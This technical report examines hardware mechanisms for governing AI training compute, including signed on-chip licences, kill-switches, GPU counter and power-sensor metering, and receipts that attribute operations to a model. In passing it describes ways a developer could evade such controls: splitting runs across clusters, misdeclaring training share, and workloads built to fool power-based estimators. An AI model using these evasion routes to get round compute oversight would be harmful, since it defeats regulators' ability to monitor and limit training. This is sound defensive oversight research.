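By late 2026, nobody had publicly demonstrated a data-centre accelerator that counts operations against a signed allowance and stops when the allowance runs out. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates on-chip metering as "requires R&D", meaning that it is technically plausible but has no working prototype. The review cites estimates of 18 months to 4 years for development, followed by 4 more years for the chips to become widespread. Petrie (2024) gave shorter estimates for firmware, of three months for a proof of concept and six for a sturdier version.

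Engineers have tested some of the components. In *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor*, Forzani (2026) wrote the circuit code for an off-switch and verified it on two small GPU designs. The switch checks an encrypted command in about 1,400 clock cycles and would take up less than a millionth of the chip's area. An outside monitor triggers it, so it has no compute allowance that runs down.

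In *WADJET*, El-Hadedy (2026) built a gate on a small programmable chip running a language model. A separate board approves each job, which on this chip is one matrix multiplication, and the gate releases the job only if it is unaltered and has not run before. In tests, the gate released all 21,000 approved jobs and none of 14,700 altered or repeated ones, adding about ten microseconds to the start of each job. The gate does not count operations, but every job states the sizes of its matrices, so the board could calculate the number of operations in advance and stop approving jobs when the total reaches a limit. A data-centre cluster would need to do this for far more jobs, across thousands of chips.

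Intel On Demand requires customers to buy licences to unlock certain processor features, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) points out. This shows that a manufacturer can sell and check licences for hardware customers already own, although Intel's licences unlock features and don't count operations.

American lawmakers have focused on where chips are. The Chip Security Act would require location verification on exported chips, according to the text quoted in TechRadar's 2025 article *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders agreed in December 2026 to attach the Act to the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed. Nvidia has developed optional software that lets data-centre operators monitor their chips' location, power and errors,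 but TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new GPU location verification feature for AI GPUs to stop smuggling* reports that the software cannot disable a chip remotely.

### How far a cluster could overrun

A chip that counts correctly stops almost exactly when its allowance reaches zero. An authority that decides to stop a cluster before then can refuse new licences, but it cannot take back the ones it has already issued to chips that work offline. Those chips can keep running until they use up their remaining allowance, so larger allowances permit a larger overrun.

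A cluster of 100,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s does 4 × 10^19 operations per second. In an hour it performs

4 × 10^19 × 3,600 = 1.44 × 10^23

which is 1.4 per cent of 10^25. The table shows how much work the cluster could do on one licence.

| Time covered by the licence | Operations | Share of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 2.4 × 10^21 | 0.02% |
| 1 hour | 1.4 × 10^23 | 1.4% |
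| 1 day | 3.5 × 10^24 | 35% |
| 3 days | 1.0 × 10^25 | 104% |
| 1 week | 2.4 × 10^25 | 242% |

With Petrie's example licence of 10^15 clock cycles, the cluster could therefore pass the European threshold twice before it needed a renewal.

Suppose the authority renews licences daily and enforces a limit of 10^25. One morning the total is 9.9 × 10^24, which is below the limit, so the authority renews the licence for another full day. By the next morning the total is 13.4 × 10^24, 34 per cent over the limit.

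The authority can avoid this by making the last licence smaller. The cluster has 10^23 operations left, which is 10^18 for each chip, enough for about 42 minutes. The authority can issue large licences early in the run and small ones near the end. Licences for less than about an hour are of little use, because the meters' uncertainty is likely to be larger than 1.4 per cent.

Smaller final licences don't help in an emergency, when the authority wants to stop a run for a reason it did not foresee. The cluster can still use every licence it has, including any the owner has saved. Petrie suggests that regulators ask for signed proof that a chip has used its old licences before they issue more.

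Very short licences would limit the damage, but the cluster would then depend on constant renewals. Petrie's 2025 paper recommends licences that last for days, to leave time to restore a broken connection. But in three days, the cluster in the table could train a model from scratch to the European threshold.

The firmware design is more tightly constrained because a chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits of permanent memory for securely recording used licences. If each licence uses one bit and a chip has 100, the authority can issue one licence every 18 days over a five-year life. In 18 days the cluster could perform about 6 × 10^25 operations. In Petrie's alternative, the chip sends a fresh request for each licence, as the security blocks do, so it needs no permanent record.

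Licences can also help with certification. If each licence works only once and the chips count correctly, the total licensed amount is an upper limit on the work those chips have done. The true total will be lower, partly because in both of Petrie's designs a chip loses its unused allowance when it powers off.

### Why a limit per chip does not limit a model

A single chip running continuously at 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s for five years would perform about 6 × 10^22 operations, less than 1 per cent of the 10^25 threshold. A limit on each chip therefore matters only insofar as it limits the total operations performed by all the chips that work on a model.

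An allowance does not determine how the owner divides the permitted operations among models. If 100,000 chips each receive 10^20 operations, the owner can train one model with 10^25 operations or ten models with 10^24 each. An authority that wants to prevent the one large model but permit the ten smaller ones cannot do so by changing the allowance.

The developer could also train a model for 9 × 10^24 operations on one cluster, copy the parameters to a second with a fresh allowance, and continue for another 9 × 10^24. Neither cluster would exceed a limit of 10^25, but the model's total would be 1.8 × 10^25. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that developers could evade caps on individual chips by splitting a run, and suggest central licence servers or limits on cluster size as additional controls.

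Capping the compute used to train a model requires a running total that covers every chip the model is trained on. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a guarantee processor that is meant to make this total possible by linking the operations on many chips to the model they produce. Without that link, a per-chip allowance limits only a company's total compute. Such a limit could still pause all large-scale training, but it would also stop the company's other work on the same chips.

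### False stops

A cluster of 100,000 chips, each with 10,000 security blocks, has a billion blocks, and a fault in any of them could spoil a chip's calculations. Limiting false stops to one a day across the cluster would require each block to average a billion days, or about 2.7 million years, between faults.

Petrie replies that chip designers already include many small circuits from outside suppliers and have established methods for testing them. Large clusters also cope with frequent failures, because developers regularly save copies of the model and restart from the latest one. At the rate that Erben and colleagues estimate, a cluster of this size already has about 48 hardware failures a day, so one more would add only 2 per cent.

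A fault that all the blocks share would be much worse, as the prepayment meters showed. If a design flaw made every block reject valid licences on the same day, every cluster with those chips would stop, and engineers could not repair the blocks because they are part of the silicon. Petrie proposes putting several different block designs in each chip to resist attackers, but this might make the chip less reliable, because a flaw in any one design could halt it.

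### Control of renewals

NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues against any built-in way to disable a chip. The company says its GPUs are in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars, and that a kill switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and a single point of failure. It compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake.

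The objection is strongest against a switch that anyone with the right code can trigger remotely. Petrie's design has no "off" command to steal. Someone who stole the signing keys could issue unlimited licences, which would defeat the limit but would not stop anyone's chips. But if someone destroyed the keys or blocked the renewals, every chip would stop when its allowance ran out. To reduce this risk, Petrie proposes keeping backup copies of the keys in several places, using different keys for different batches of chips, and issuing licences long enough to outlast a disruption. A government could also limit the requirement to large training clusters, which would exclude the scanners and cars.

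These measures protect the keys but don't settle who should hold them. Whoever signs the licences can shut down a company's data centres, for any reason, by not signing a renewal. Petrie's 2024 paper advises against giving this power to chipmakers, which might approve licences to avoid bad publicity, and suggests that several regulators share it. If three regulators must all sign, a thief needs all three keys, but any one regulator can stop the chips. If any two of the three are enough, a thief needs only two keys, but no single regulator can block a renewal.

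Al Ramiah and colleagues would make renewal automatic under normal conditions and allow refusals in high-risk cases, such as when someone has moved a chip to a prohibited country. Chip owners would be better protected if the law listed the grounds for refusal and allowed a quick appeal. But the appeal would have to finish before the current licence ran out, which is another reason to make licences long, and longer licences could allow a larger overrun.

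Cutting the power is a simpler option for a government that knows where a data centre is. Koopmanschap and Barten note that an operator can do this for all the chips in a facility from a single point, and they treat it as the last resort if other controls fail. It requires no new circuits and works on chips of any age. An allowance inside the chip is most useful where inspectors can't reach the power switch, for example after someone has smuggled the chips abroad.

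## What chip counters and power readings can measure

Certified totals and automatic cut-offs both need a sensor that responds to the operations a chip performs. Data-centre chips already give their operators dozens of readings, but the standard ones are percentages, clock speeds, watts and bytes, not running totals of operations. An inspector can convert some of these to an operation count by multiplying them by known properties of the chip. Others only tend to rise when the chip does more arithmetic, so the inspector has to work out the conversion from test runs and accept a larger error.

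### What current chips report

An Nvidia H100 contains 132 processing blocks called streaming multiprocessors. Each has general-purpose arithmetic units and tensor cores, which are circuits that multiply and add small blocks of numbers. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026), a study by Nvidia engineers, reports that the tensor cores in one multiprocessor can perform 4,096 16-bit operations per clock cycle. The general-purpose units can perform 256 32-bit operations per cycle.

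AI arithmetic is mostly matrix multiplication, so it runs mostly on the tensor cores. Pedersen and colleagues cite a share of 99.8 per cent for one common type of language-model layer. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) gives "over 90%" for language models in general. A meter that counted only tensor-core operations would miss 0.2 per cent of all operations by the first figure and less than 10 per cent by the second.

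NVIDIA Run:ai's *GPU Profiling Metrics* and the Kempner Institute's *DCGM Metrics Reference* list readings that an operator can collect through Nvidia's management software. The table covers the main ones and the basic readings that come with the driver.

| Reading | What it measures | Relation to operations |
|---|---|---|
| GPU utilisation | share of time in which any program was running | shows that the chip was in use, but not how much it did |
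| Multiprocessor activity | share of clock cycles in which a multiprocessor had work | loose proxy |
| Tensor activity | share of clock cycles in which the tensor cores were working | gives a count if the clock speed and number format are known |
| Memory activity | share of time or cycles in which the memory was busy | loose proxy |
| Link traffic | bytes sent to and from other chips | measures communication, not arithmetic |
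| Clock speed | cycles per second | converts activity into operations |
| Power and energy | watts, and joules over time | proxy whose conversion depends on the work |

NVIDIA describes the profiling readings as "interval averages, not a kernel trace". They show how busy the GPU was on average over each interval, but not which kernels (programs that run on the GPU) it was running.

Other manufacturers have their own tools. Omnia's *DCGM Metrics* lists a separate collection program for AMD's chips. For Google's TPUs, the benchmark *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026) takes the operation count from traces recorded by the XLA compiler. That count comes from the compiler's analysis of the program, not from a sensor in the chip. A regulator that wanted comparable totals from all three companies would have to define its own reading and test it on each type of chip.

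### Why "GPU utilisation" is not a count

NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide* (2025) defines GPU utilisation as the percentage of time during which one or more kernels were executing, measured over a sample period of between a sixth of a second and one second. This differs from the utilisation in the compute formulas, because a kernel that used only one of the H100's 132 multiprocessors would keep the reading at 100 per cent, as would a kernel that used all of them.

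The European Commission's hardware formula uses the "average percentage of GPU utilisation", so a provider could make an incorrect legal declaration by entering the utilisation figure from its management software instead of the percentage of theoretical peak that its chips achieve. If the software shows 95 per cent and the chips achieve 40 per cent, the provider would declare more than twice the correct total.

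Memory utilisation has the same weakness. NVIDIA defines it as the percentage of time the chip spent reading or writing its main memory, regardless of how fast the data moved.

Readings that look alike can be defined differently. In tests for *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring*, Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues (2026) found that multiprocessor utilisation sometimes exceeded GPU utilisation. They had expected it never to, since a multiprocessor can work only while a kernel is running. One reading is a share of clock cycles and the other a share of time, and the number of cycles in a second depends on the clock speed.

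If a chip works for half a second at 1,800 megahertz (MHz) and idles for half a second at 600 MHz, it runs 900 million busy cycles and 300 million idle ones. It is therefore active for 75 per cent of the cycles but only 50 per cent of the time. An inspector who multiplied 75 per cent by the full speed of 1,800 MHz would overstate the work by 50 per cent.

### Counting instructions

The most direct method is to count the arithmetic instructions that a chip executes. Nvidia's profiling program, Nsight Compute, does this for each kernel. In *Pagoda* (2025), a study of neural networks on small devices, researchers used it to check their own estimates of operations. They ran 20 batches of each workload and calculated the total as

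operations = additions + multiplications + 2 × combined multiply-add steps

Each tensor-core instruction performs many operations, so the researchers multiplied the count of these instructions by a fixed factor for that generation of chip. An error in the factor would change the total number of tensor-core operations by the same proportion. The researchers had to run the test on a desktop GPU because the small Jetson devices in their study could not report all the necessary readings.

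Developers use profilers for short tests rather than months-long training runs. Pedersen and colleagues note that profilers noticeably slow the program and users must set them up for each job. An inspector could still use one to calibrate a simpler meter.

### Counting from tensor activity

Pedersen and colleagues combine two readings that Nvidia chips already provide at almost no cost in speed. They multiply tensor activity by the clock speed as a share of its maximum, which gives the share of peak performance that the tensor cores achieved. They call the result overall FLOP utilisation. The same readings can give an operation count:

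operations = tensor activity × clock cycles elapsed × operations per cycle

For 16-bit arithmetic, an H100 can perform 132 × 4,096 = 540,672 operations per cycle. If its tensor cores are active for half of a 30-second interval at an average of 1,352 MHz, the count is

0.5 × (1.352 × 10^9 × 30) × 540,672 ≈ 1.1 × 10^16

This calculation assumes that the tensor cores do a full cycle's work in every active cycle. It also depends on the number format, which can't be determined from the activity reading. In an 8-bit format, the same reading would correspond to 2.2 × 10^16 operations, because the H100 performs twice as many per cycle. Pedersen and colleagues present it as an advantage that their measure doesn't depend on format, and it is one for monitoring efficiency, but a compute meter would need either a separate counter for each format or reliable evidence of which formats the run used.

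Clock speed readings introduce a small error because the chip averages tensor activity over the whole interval but reports the clock speed at a single instant. The clock speed can vary widely between readings, and during one long matrix multiplication it moved between about 1,200 and 1,560 MHz. In a 50-minute test with one reading every 30 seconds, this sampling added an error of less than 0.22 percentage points to a utilisation of about 55 per cent, so it barely affects a long run.

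The H100's tensor cores also have a lower maximum clock speed in the common training formats than the rest of the multiprocessor, 1,830 MHz instead of 1,980 MHz. Using the wrong maximum would cause the same 8 per cent error on every chip. Pedersen and colleagues say that no public document gives a separate tensor-core speed for the newer GB200.

### Padding in matrix multiplication

GPU software splits a large matrix multiplication into rectangular tiles. If the matrix does not divide evenly, the software pads the last tiles with zeros, and the chip multiplies those zeros too. Like recomputation, padding adds executed operations that the model's mathematics does not require, but the European Commission's list of exclusions does not include padding.

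Multiplying the two 10,000 × 10,000 matrices in the earlier calibration example takes 2 × 10^12 operations by the ordinary method. With tiles of 128 in each dimension, the software pads each dimension from 10,000 to 10,112, and the chip executes 1.0112³ = 1.034 times as many operations. An inspector who overlooked this padding would conclude that an accurate meter read 3.4 per cent high, and would wrongly reduce every later reading.

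Pedersen and colleagues measured how much padding adds to the operation count on H100 and GB200 chips. For large matrices with dimensions in multiples of 128, it added 2 to 3 per cent on average and about 9 per cent at most. For large matrices of arbitrary size, it added around 5 per cent on average, and for very small ones it could add more than 50 per cent. An inspector who knows the tile sizes can predict the padding. For one family of Nvidia kernels, a formula based on the tiles matched the profiler's count to within 1,000 operations.

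### Accuracy on newer chips

To test the method on known workloads, Pedersen and colleagues ran 500 random matrix multiplications for each of seven combinations of chip and number format, three on the H100 and four on the GB200. Each ran for five minutes. They calculated the true utilisation from the matrix dimensions and running time, and compared it with the figure from the counters.

The raw figure was usually 1 to 2 percentage points too high, mostly because of padding. With the padding removed, the average error on the H100 was 0.06 points for 16-bit arithmetic, 0.07 for 8-bit and 0.50 for TF32, an intermediate format. On the GB200 the corrected figure stayed about 1 point too low. In each combination, 95 to 100 per cent of the tests came within 2 points.

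An error in measured utilisation is larger when expressed as a share of the operations performed. If a chip runs at 40 per cent of its peak, an error of 2 percentage points is 5 per cent of its operations, and the GB200's shortfall of 1 point is 2.5 per cent. All GB200s would share that shortfall, but an inspector could correct for it by calibration if it was consistent. Part of the raw error would not matter under a rule based on executed operations, because the chip does perform the padded multiplications.

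Measurements from real training agreed less closely. The engineers compared the counters with the utilisation that developers' software had reported for 608 jobs, which ran on between 8 and 5,888 H100s. Average utilisation was almost identical, at 25.0 per cent from the counters and 25.1 per cent from the software. But for individual jobs the two differed by an average of 6.2 percentage points, about a quarter of the typical reading. Agreement was better for large jobs, with an average gap of under 5 points in every group with at least 768 chips.

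Several of the largest gaps came from mistakes in the developers' formulas. For one 288-chip job, the reported utilisation was 54 per cent, but the counters showed 26 per cent. Its software treated parts of a mixture-of-experts model as four times their actual width and overstated the operations about threefold. A similar honest mistake in a declaration to the European Commission could put a model in the wrong legal category.

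Pedersen and colleagues conclude that serious disagreements consistently came from the formulas, not the counters, but their own example does not fully support this. After they corrected the formula, the job's reported utilisation fell to 18 per cent, which left the counter reading nearly 40 per cent higher than the formula's result. Padding of the usual size would not explain so large a gap.

For another job, involving a video-generation model, the reported utilisation was 26 per cent, while the counters showed 34 per cent. The formula behind the reported figure had left out recomputation (repeated forward passes), and including it raised the figure to 33 per cent. Because the counters include recomputation, a regulator would have to correct their readings for it under the present European rules.

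The largest test covered 711 hours of training on 6,144 GB200s, or about 4.4 million chip-hours. The two measures agreed to within 1 percentage point on average, even though the run mixed 4-bit, 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic. To combine the formats, however, the engineers needed the number of operations in each, which the counters do not provide. The test is the best public evidence that existing chips can support something close to a direct count at large scale, but it comes from the company that makes the chips. The engineers were also looking for inefficient jobs, so the jobs' owners had no reason to mislead them.

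### Power sensors

Power is a less direct measure of compute than chip counters, but an outsider can check it with an instrument that the chipmaker did not build. Most recent Nvidia GPUs also have a built-in power sensor, which measures current from the voltage across a small resistor on the circuit board.

Early tests of these sensors found serious faults. *Part-time Power Measurements* (Yang, Adámek and Armour, 2023) examined more than 70 Nvidia GPUs, from the first generation with a power reading to the H100, and compared some of them with an external meter that took 5,000 samples a second. It found errors of about 5 per cent, or 35 watts on a chip drawing 700, although Nvidia's documentation stated that the readings were accurate to within 5 watts.

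The researchers also found that the A100 and H100 measured power for only 25 per cent of the running time. When they ran the same program repeatedly on an A100, the readings ranged from 80 to 200 watts, depending on which part of the program the sensor sampled. A training run with a regular cycle could produce the same kind of error for months. The researchers published a software library of better measurement practices, which reduced energy errors by 35 per cent on average in their test cases.

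According to *PowerSensor3* (2025), an Nvidia driver update in May 2023 added instantaneous power readings to the averages already available, but new values still arrive only about ten times a second. Few studies have tested the power sensors in AMD's chips.

Nvidia also provides a counter for total energy, so the operator does not have to add up power readings. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports that Nvidia publishes no accuracy figure for this counter on the A100. For its own measurements, the paper assumes an error of up to 5 per cent, a figure that Nvidia's documentation gives for the power readings of much older chips.

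External meters can be far more accurate. In a test described in *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks* (2025), researchers checked the built-in readings of a machine with four H100s against a calibrated laboratory meter. The meter's error is at most 0.07 per cent of the reading plus 0.04 per cent of the measuring range. On a range of 4,000 watts, a reading of 1,000 watts could be wrong by up to 2.3 watts (0.7 + 1.6), or about 0.2 per cent. But the researchers connected the meter to the machine's power supplies, so it measured the electricity used by the processors, memory and other parts as well as the H100s.

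A percentage error in a power reading produces a larger percentage error in the estimated number of operations, because a chip uses some of its power for things other than arithmetic. If a chip draws 400 watts and 100 of them are fixed overhead, a 5 per cent error in the reading is 20 watts. Arithmetic uses the other 300 watts, so the estimate of operations is off by 6.7 per cent. Uncertainty about how much energy each operation takes is a further source of error.

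### The Jetson experiment

In 2026 an independent researcher tried to use chip readings to estimate how many operations a training run performed, without seeing its code. The first experiment used a Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia computer for hobbyists and prototypes that draws at most 25 watts.

The estimate starts from the energy used above the idle level and removes the parts that do no arithmetic:

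operations = (E − m × M − P × t) / e

Here E is the energy above idle, M is the amount of data moved to and from memory, m is the energy per unit of data moved, P is the fixed overhead power of running any job, t is the duration, and e is the energy per operation.

Suppose a job uses 100,000 joules above idle in 1,000 seconds. Moving 200 terabytes of data at 50 joules per terabyte takes 10,000 joules, and an overhead of 20 watts takes another 20,000. That leaves 70,000 joules for arithmetic. At one joule per trillion operations, the job performed 7 × 10^16 operations.

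The researcher calibrated the equation in two stages. To find the idle level, software read the idle Jetson's power sensor twice a second for 90 seconds, and the median was 0.64 watts. The researcher then set the other constants, m, P and e, to the values that best fit training jobs with known operation counts. Memory traffic needed its own conversion because the Jetson reports how often its memory controller is active, not how many bytes it moves.

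The researcher got the true counts from a tool in the PyTorch programming library that records the dimensions of every matrix as the program runs. Multiplying an m × k matrix by a k × n matrix takes about 2 × m × k × n operations, and the tool adds these up. The total is the arithmetic specified in the program, without padding.

The researcher trained small language models on random tokens, all in a 32-bit format. Of 26 configurations, 21 kept the chip in use at least 80 per cent of the time, and the researcher discarded the rest as unlike serious training. In each of 200 trials, the researcher used 14 randomly chosen configurations to set the constants and the other 7 to test them.

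The mean absolute error was 4.5 per cent, with almost no overall tendency to read high or low. But in 59 per cent of the trials, at least one of the seven test workloads had an error of more than 10 per cent, which is roughly what we would expect if each workload had a 12 per cent chance of such an error. The average accuracy is encouraging, but a regulator has to judge one particular model, and the method would sometimes be badly wrong about it.

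### The V100 experiment

The second experiment used two V100s, data-centre GPUs that Nvidia introduced in 2017 and that developers once used to train leading models. Each chip held a complete copy of the model, and after every step the two averaged their corrections over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs. The equation therefore included an extra term for the energy used by NVLink traffic.

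The researcher again read power from the built-in sensors twice a second. They estimated memory traffic by multiplying the share of time the memory was active by its maximum speed of 900 gigabytes per second. This assumes the memory always ran at full speed when active. The NVLink reading was better because the chip reports the number of bytes.

The researcher ran 88 model configurations ten times each, all in a 16-bit format. The models had 3 to 32 layers and processed text sequences of 128 to 4,096 tokens. The researcher used two-thirds of the configurations to set the constants and the rest to test them, repeating this for 200 random splits.

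| Method | Median absolute error |
|---|---|
| Power, memory and NVLink readings in the equation | 15.1% |
| Power alone in the equation | 12.9% |
| Small neural network using all the readings | 10.4% |

The results do not settle whether a regulator would need only power meters. Removing the NVLink reading alone made no difference, and removing the memory reading as well improved the result. The researcher took this as good news, since power meters might then be enough. But the neural network, which did best, used both readings, along with the duration and several ratios.

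These errors are medians, so they are not directly comparable with the Jetson's 4.5 per cent, which is a mean. With a median error of 10.4 per cent, half of the estimates were off by more than that. If the errors were normally distributed, their standard uncertainty would be about 15 per cent, the value used earlier for the European Commission's 30 per cent margin. Power readings of this quality would be no more precise than the declarations they were meant to check, but they would not rely on the developer's own calculations.

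Adding more chips might not reduce the error. The error probably comes from the dimensions of the model, in which case it would be the same for every chip in a training run.

The researcher also tested workloads built to mislead the estimator. These raised the median error to about 25 per cent, and the worst under-count was 41 per cent.

Both experiments used old or small hardware, and the models learned nothing useful because they were trained on random text. The same person designed the estimator and tried to defeat it, so an outside team might have found different weaknesses. The test workloads also came from the same script as the calibration workloads and ran on the same machine, which probably made them easier to predict than a real developer's program. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a similar test on a frontier cluster.

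### Energy per operation on the A100

Kimpson and colleagues help explain why power gives such rough estimates. They measured the energy per operation on an A100, the successor to Nvidia's V100 data-centre GPU, by running matrix multiplications of known size in 60 combinations of number format, memory arrangement and input values.

The energy ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules per operation (a picojoule is 10^-12 joules), a factor of about 25. Number format had the largest effect. With everything else fixed, the format that used the most energy took 13.5 times as much as the one that used the least, because wider numbers need more circuitry. Changing the values in the matrices changed the energy by a factor of 1.9, because a chip uses energy when its transistors switch, and the values affect how many of them switch. The memory arrangement changed the energy by only 4 per cent, though the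 researchers expect it to matter more for programs that spend much of their time moving data.

Knowing the number format removes most of this uncertainty, but not all of it. In 16-bit arithmetic, the energy still ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules per operation. Suppose a meter shows that a cluster of A100s used 1.65 × 10^13 joules, about 4.6 gigawatt-hours. The number of operations could then be anything from

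1.65 × 10^13 / (2.19 × 10^-12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^24

to

1.65 × 10^13 / (1.10 × 10^-12) = 1.5 × 10^25

The European threshold is in the middle of this range. An honest developer's training run should be easier to measure, because the test included extreme inputs, such as matrices full of zeros, that ordinary training would not contain. The V100 workloads all used the same format and similar data, which may be why their errors were smaller.

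The A100's idle power also varied, from 63 to 96 watts, depending on whether a program had loaded and how recently the chip had been busy. An inspector who measured idle power only once, as in the Jetson experiment, could subtract the wrong amount.

Kimpson and colleagues conclude that, even with the declared format confirmed, a power record could in the worst case fail to rule out undeclared work equal to between 0.41 and 1.16 times the machine's full capacity in that format. Further checks and assumptions could reduce the upper figure to about 0.06.

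The measurements come from the A100's own energy counter, not an external meter, and the calculation does not extend to a whole data centre. The researchers could not fix the chip's clock speed, so they estimated the effect of voltage, which they put at a further factor of about 1.5. Three more A100s of the same model gave figures within 2 to 3 per cent of each other. This favours metering, because a laboratory could calibrate a few chips and apply the results to others of the same type, provided they ran under the same conditions.

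More evidence from real training would help. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) notes that an earlier model linking utilisation to power had not been validated against measured power, and aims to validate it for language-model training whose speed is limited mainly by arithmetic.

### Direct counting and power compared

| | Tensor activity and clock | Power readings |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | executed operations on the tensor cores, if the format is known | energy, which the inspector converts into operations |
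| Best evidence | within 2 points of utilisation in 95 to 100% of tests on H100s and GB200s, after removing padding | mean error of 4.5% on a Jetson, median of 10.4% on two V100s |
| Independence from the chipmaker | low | high with an external meter, low with the built-in sensor |
| Retrofitting | software on existing chips | software for the built-in sensor, new equipment for an external meter |

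On present evidence, counters are clearly more accurate than power readings. They also measure arithmetic directly, so changes in temperature or input values do not alter how many operations a reading represents. Power estimates have to account for all these effects with a few constants.

The weakness of counters is that outsiders have to rely on the chipmaker's description of what they count. A question on NVIDIA's developer forum quotes the descriptions of two readings, one for the "Tensor" pipeline and one for the "Tensor Core" pipeline. Each description contains only a list of the pipeline's instructions and a note that it is different from the other pipeline. A meter that used the wrong reading could miss much of the arithmetic. An inspector would need to test the chosen counter on each new generation of chip by running calculations of known size, and would also need safeguards against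 tampering with the readings.

An external power meter avoids that dependence. The regulator can choose the instrument, have a laboratory certify it and attach it to the supply. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded a GPU's current with a Rogowski coil outside the chip, but to tell kinds of work apart rather than to count operations. The household meters that read too high in the Twente tests also used Rogowski coils, so this coil could have the same weakness. The regulator would still need sample chips to find the energy per operation, but it could buy those without the manufacturer's help.

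Counters are easier to introduce than software that reports utilisation, because they require no change to a job's code. Pedersen and colleagues found that in a group of Nvidia's own clusters, only about 20 per cent of workloads had such software, whereas the counters covered every job. Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* describes an agent program that already collects recurring readings from the machines that customers enrol. The built-in power sensor is just as easy to use, whereas external meters must be installed in the data centre. A meter on the main supply would also count losses in power conversion and the electricity used for cooling.

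Monfared and colleagues propose a method that needs neither chip counters nor power readings. An outside computer sends the GPU calculations at random moments and times the answers, which come back more slowly when the chip is busy with other work. They describe the results as indications of use, not proof, and the method does not measure total compute. The test calculations also take up some of the chip's time and power.

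Tensor activity is the better starting point for a metered total, and an external power meter is more useful as a check on it. Suppose the counters on a cluster of A100s show 5 × 10^24 operations in 16-bit arithmetic. By the measurements above, that work should use between 5.5 × 10^12 and 1.1 × 10^13 joules. If the external meter shows 2 × 10^13 joules after a reasonable allowance for cooling and other equipment, the inspector has grounds to ask what the chips used the remaining energy for.

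## Assigning counted operations to one model

Legal thresholds apply to models, but a chip's counter does not show which model its operations helped to produce.

Suppose the meters on a cluster show 1.2 × 10^25 operations over three months. The developer used

- 7 × 10^24 to train the model it released
- 3 × 10^24 to answer customers' requests
- 1.5 × 10^24 on a training run that it abandoned
- 0.5 × 10^24 on work that it lost when chips failed and it had to go back to the last checkpoint (a saved copy of the model).

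The developer also built the released model on a checkpoint from the year before, which had taken 4 × 10^24 operations on a different cluster. The released model therefore took 11 × 10^24 operations in total, which is above the European threshold. The meter reading includes 5 × 10^24 operations unrelated to that model and omits the 4 × 10^24 used for the checkpoint.

Developers could supply this breakdown themselves, but a dishonest one could falsify it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives the example of a company that claims to use 80 per cent of its data centre for customers and 20 per cent for training, when the whole facility is training one model. The company would be declaring a fifth of the model's true training compute.

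### Receipts that travel with the data

In the design by Petrie and colleagues, a guarantee processor sits between each chip and the rest of the cluster, so everything the chip sends or receives passes through it. The processor attaches a signed receipt to each intermediate result, such as a set of corrections or part of the model, recording how many operations went into that result. The next processor adds its own chip's operations to the count and passes on a new receipt. An inspector can use these receipts to trace a finished model back to its random starting parameters.

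Petrie and Aarne describe how this could work across many chips:

1. The operator switches each chip off and on again, which erases any stored data.
2. The guarantee processor gives the chip a new session number and sets its counter to zero.
3. When the chip sends data, its processor attaches its whole log, which lists every session that could have influenced the data and the operations counted in each.
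4. The receiving processor adds any sessions missing from its own log. If a session is already there, it keeps the higher count.
5. When data leaves the cluster, the processor can issue a signed certificate containing the detailed log.

Each entry takes 28 bytes, 16 for the session number and 12 for the count, so a log covering a million chips would take about 30 megabytes. A full record of the programs the chips ran would be far larger. At Petrie and Aarne's estimate of 10 kilobytes per second per chip, 100,000 chips would produce a gigabyte every second, or about 5 petabytes in 60 days.

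They consider 30 megabytes insignificant next to the gigabytes that chips typically exchange. A log that size would add 30 per cent to a 100-megabyte message, but a cluster of 100,000 chips would need a log of only about 3 megabytes.

The log gives an upper limit on the operations used for a model, because it includes all the work that could have influenced the result, whether or not it did. If a chip answers customers' requests for an hour and then joins a training run in the same session, that hour's operations count toward the model's total. Operators would have to restart chips between jobs to keep the totals separate. If chips reload a checkpoint after a failure without restarting, their counters still include the lost work. An abandoned run is excluded from the total if its results never reach the released model and the chips restart before their next job.

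When a result is large, a chip may keep calculating after its processor has sent the log but before the processor has sent all the data, so the log may miss some operations. Petrie and Aarne propose adding an allowance for this extra work to the log in advance and halting the transfer if the chip exceeds it. Any overstatement from the allowance would not build up from one message to the next, because receiving processors keep the highest count for each session instead of adding the counts.

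The developer would not have to reveal the exact total. Guarantee processors could combine the receipts and disclose only that training a model took fewer than an agreed number of operations. They could also block any step that would take a model's total past a limit, which an allowance on each chip cannot do.

The scheme is still a sketch. It assumes that every guarantee processor already has a reliable count of its own chip's operations, and Petrie and Aarne do not report a prototype.

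### Merging two branches

Receipts have to list each source separately because developers often reuse and combine models. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 6 × 10^24 operations and makes two copies, branch A and branch B. It trains branch A for another 1 × 10^24 operations and branch B for another 2 × 10^24, on different chips, and then merges them into one model.

| Source, in units of 10^24 operations | Receipt for branch A | Receipt for branch B | Merged model |
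|---|---|---|---|
| Chips that trained the base | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Chips that trained branch A | 1 | – | 1 |
| Chips that trained branch B | – | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 7 | 8 | 9 |

The correct total is 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the European threshold. Adding the two branch totals would count the base twice and give 15 × 10^24, well above the threshold.

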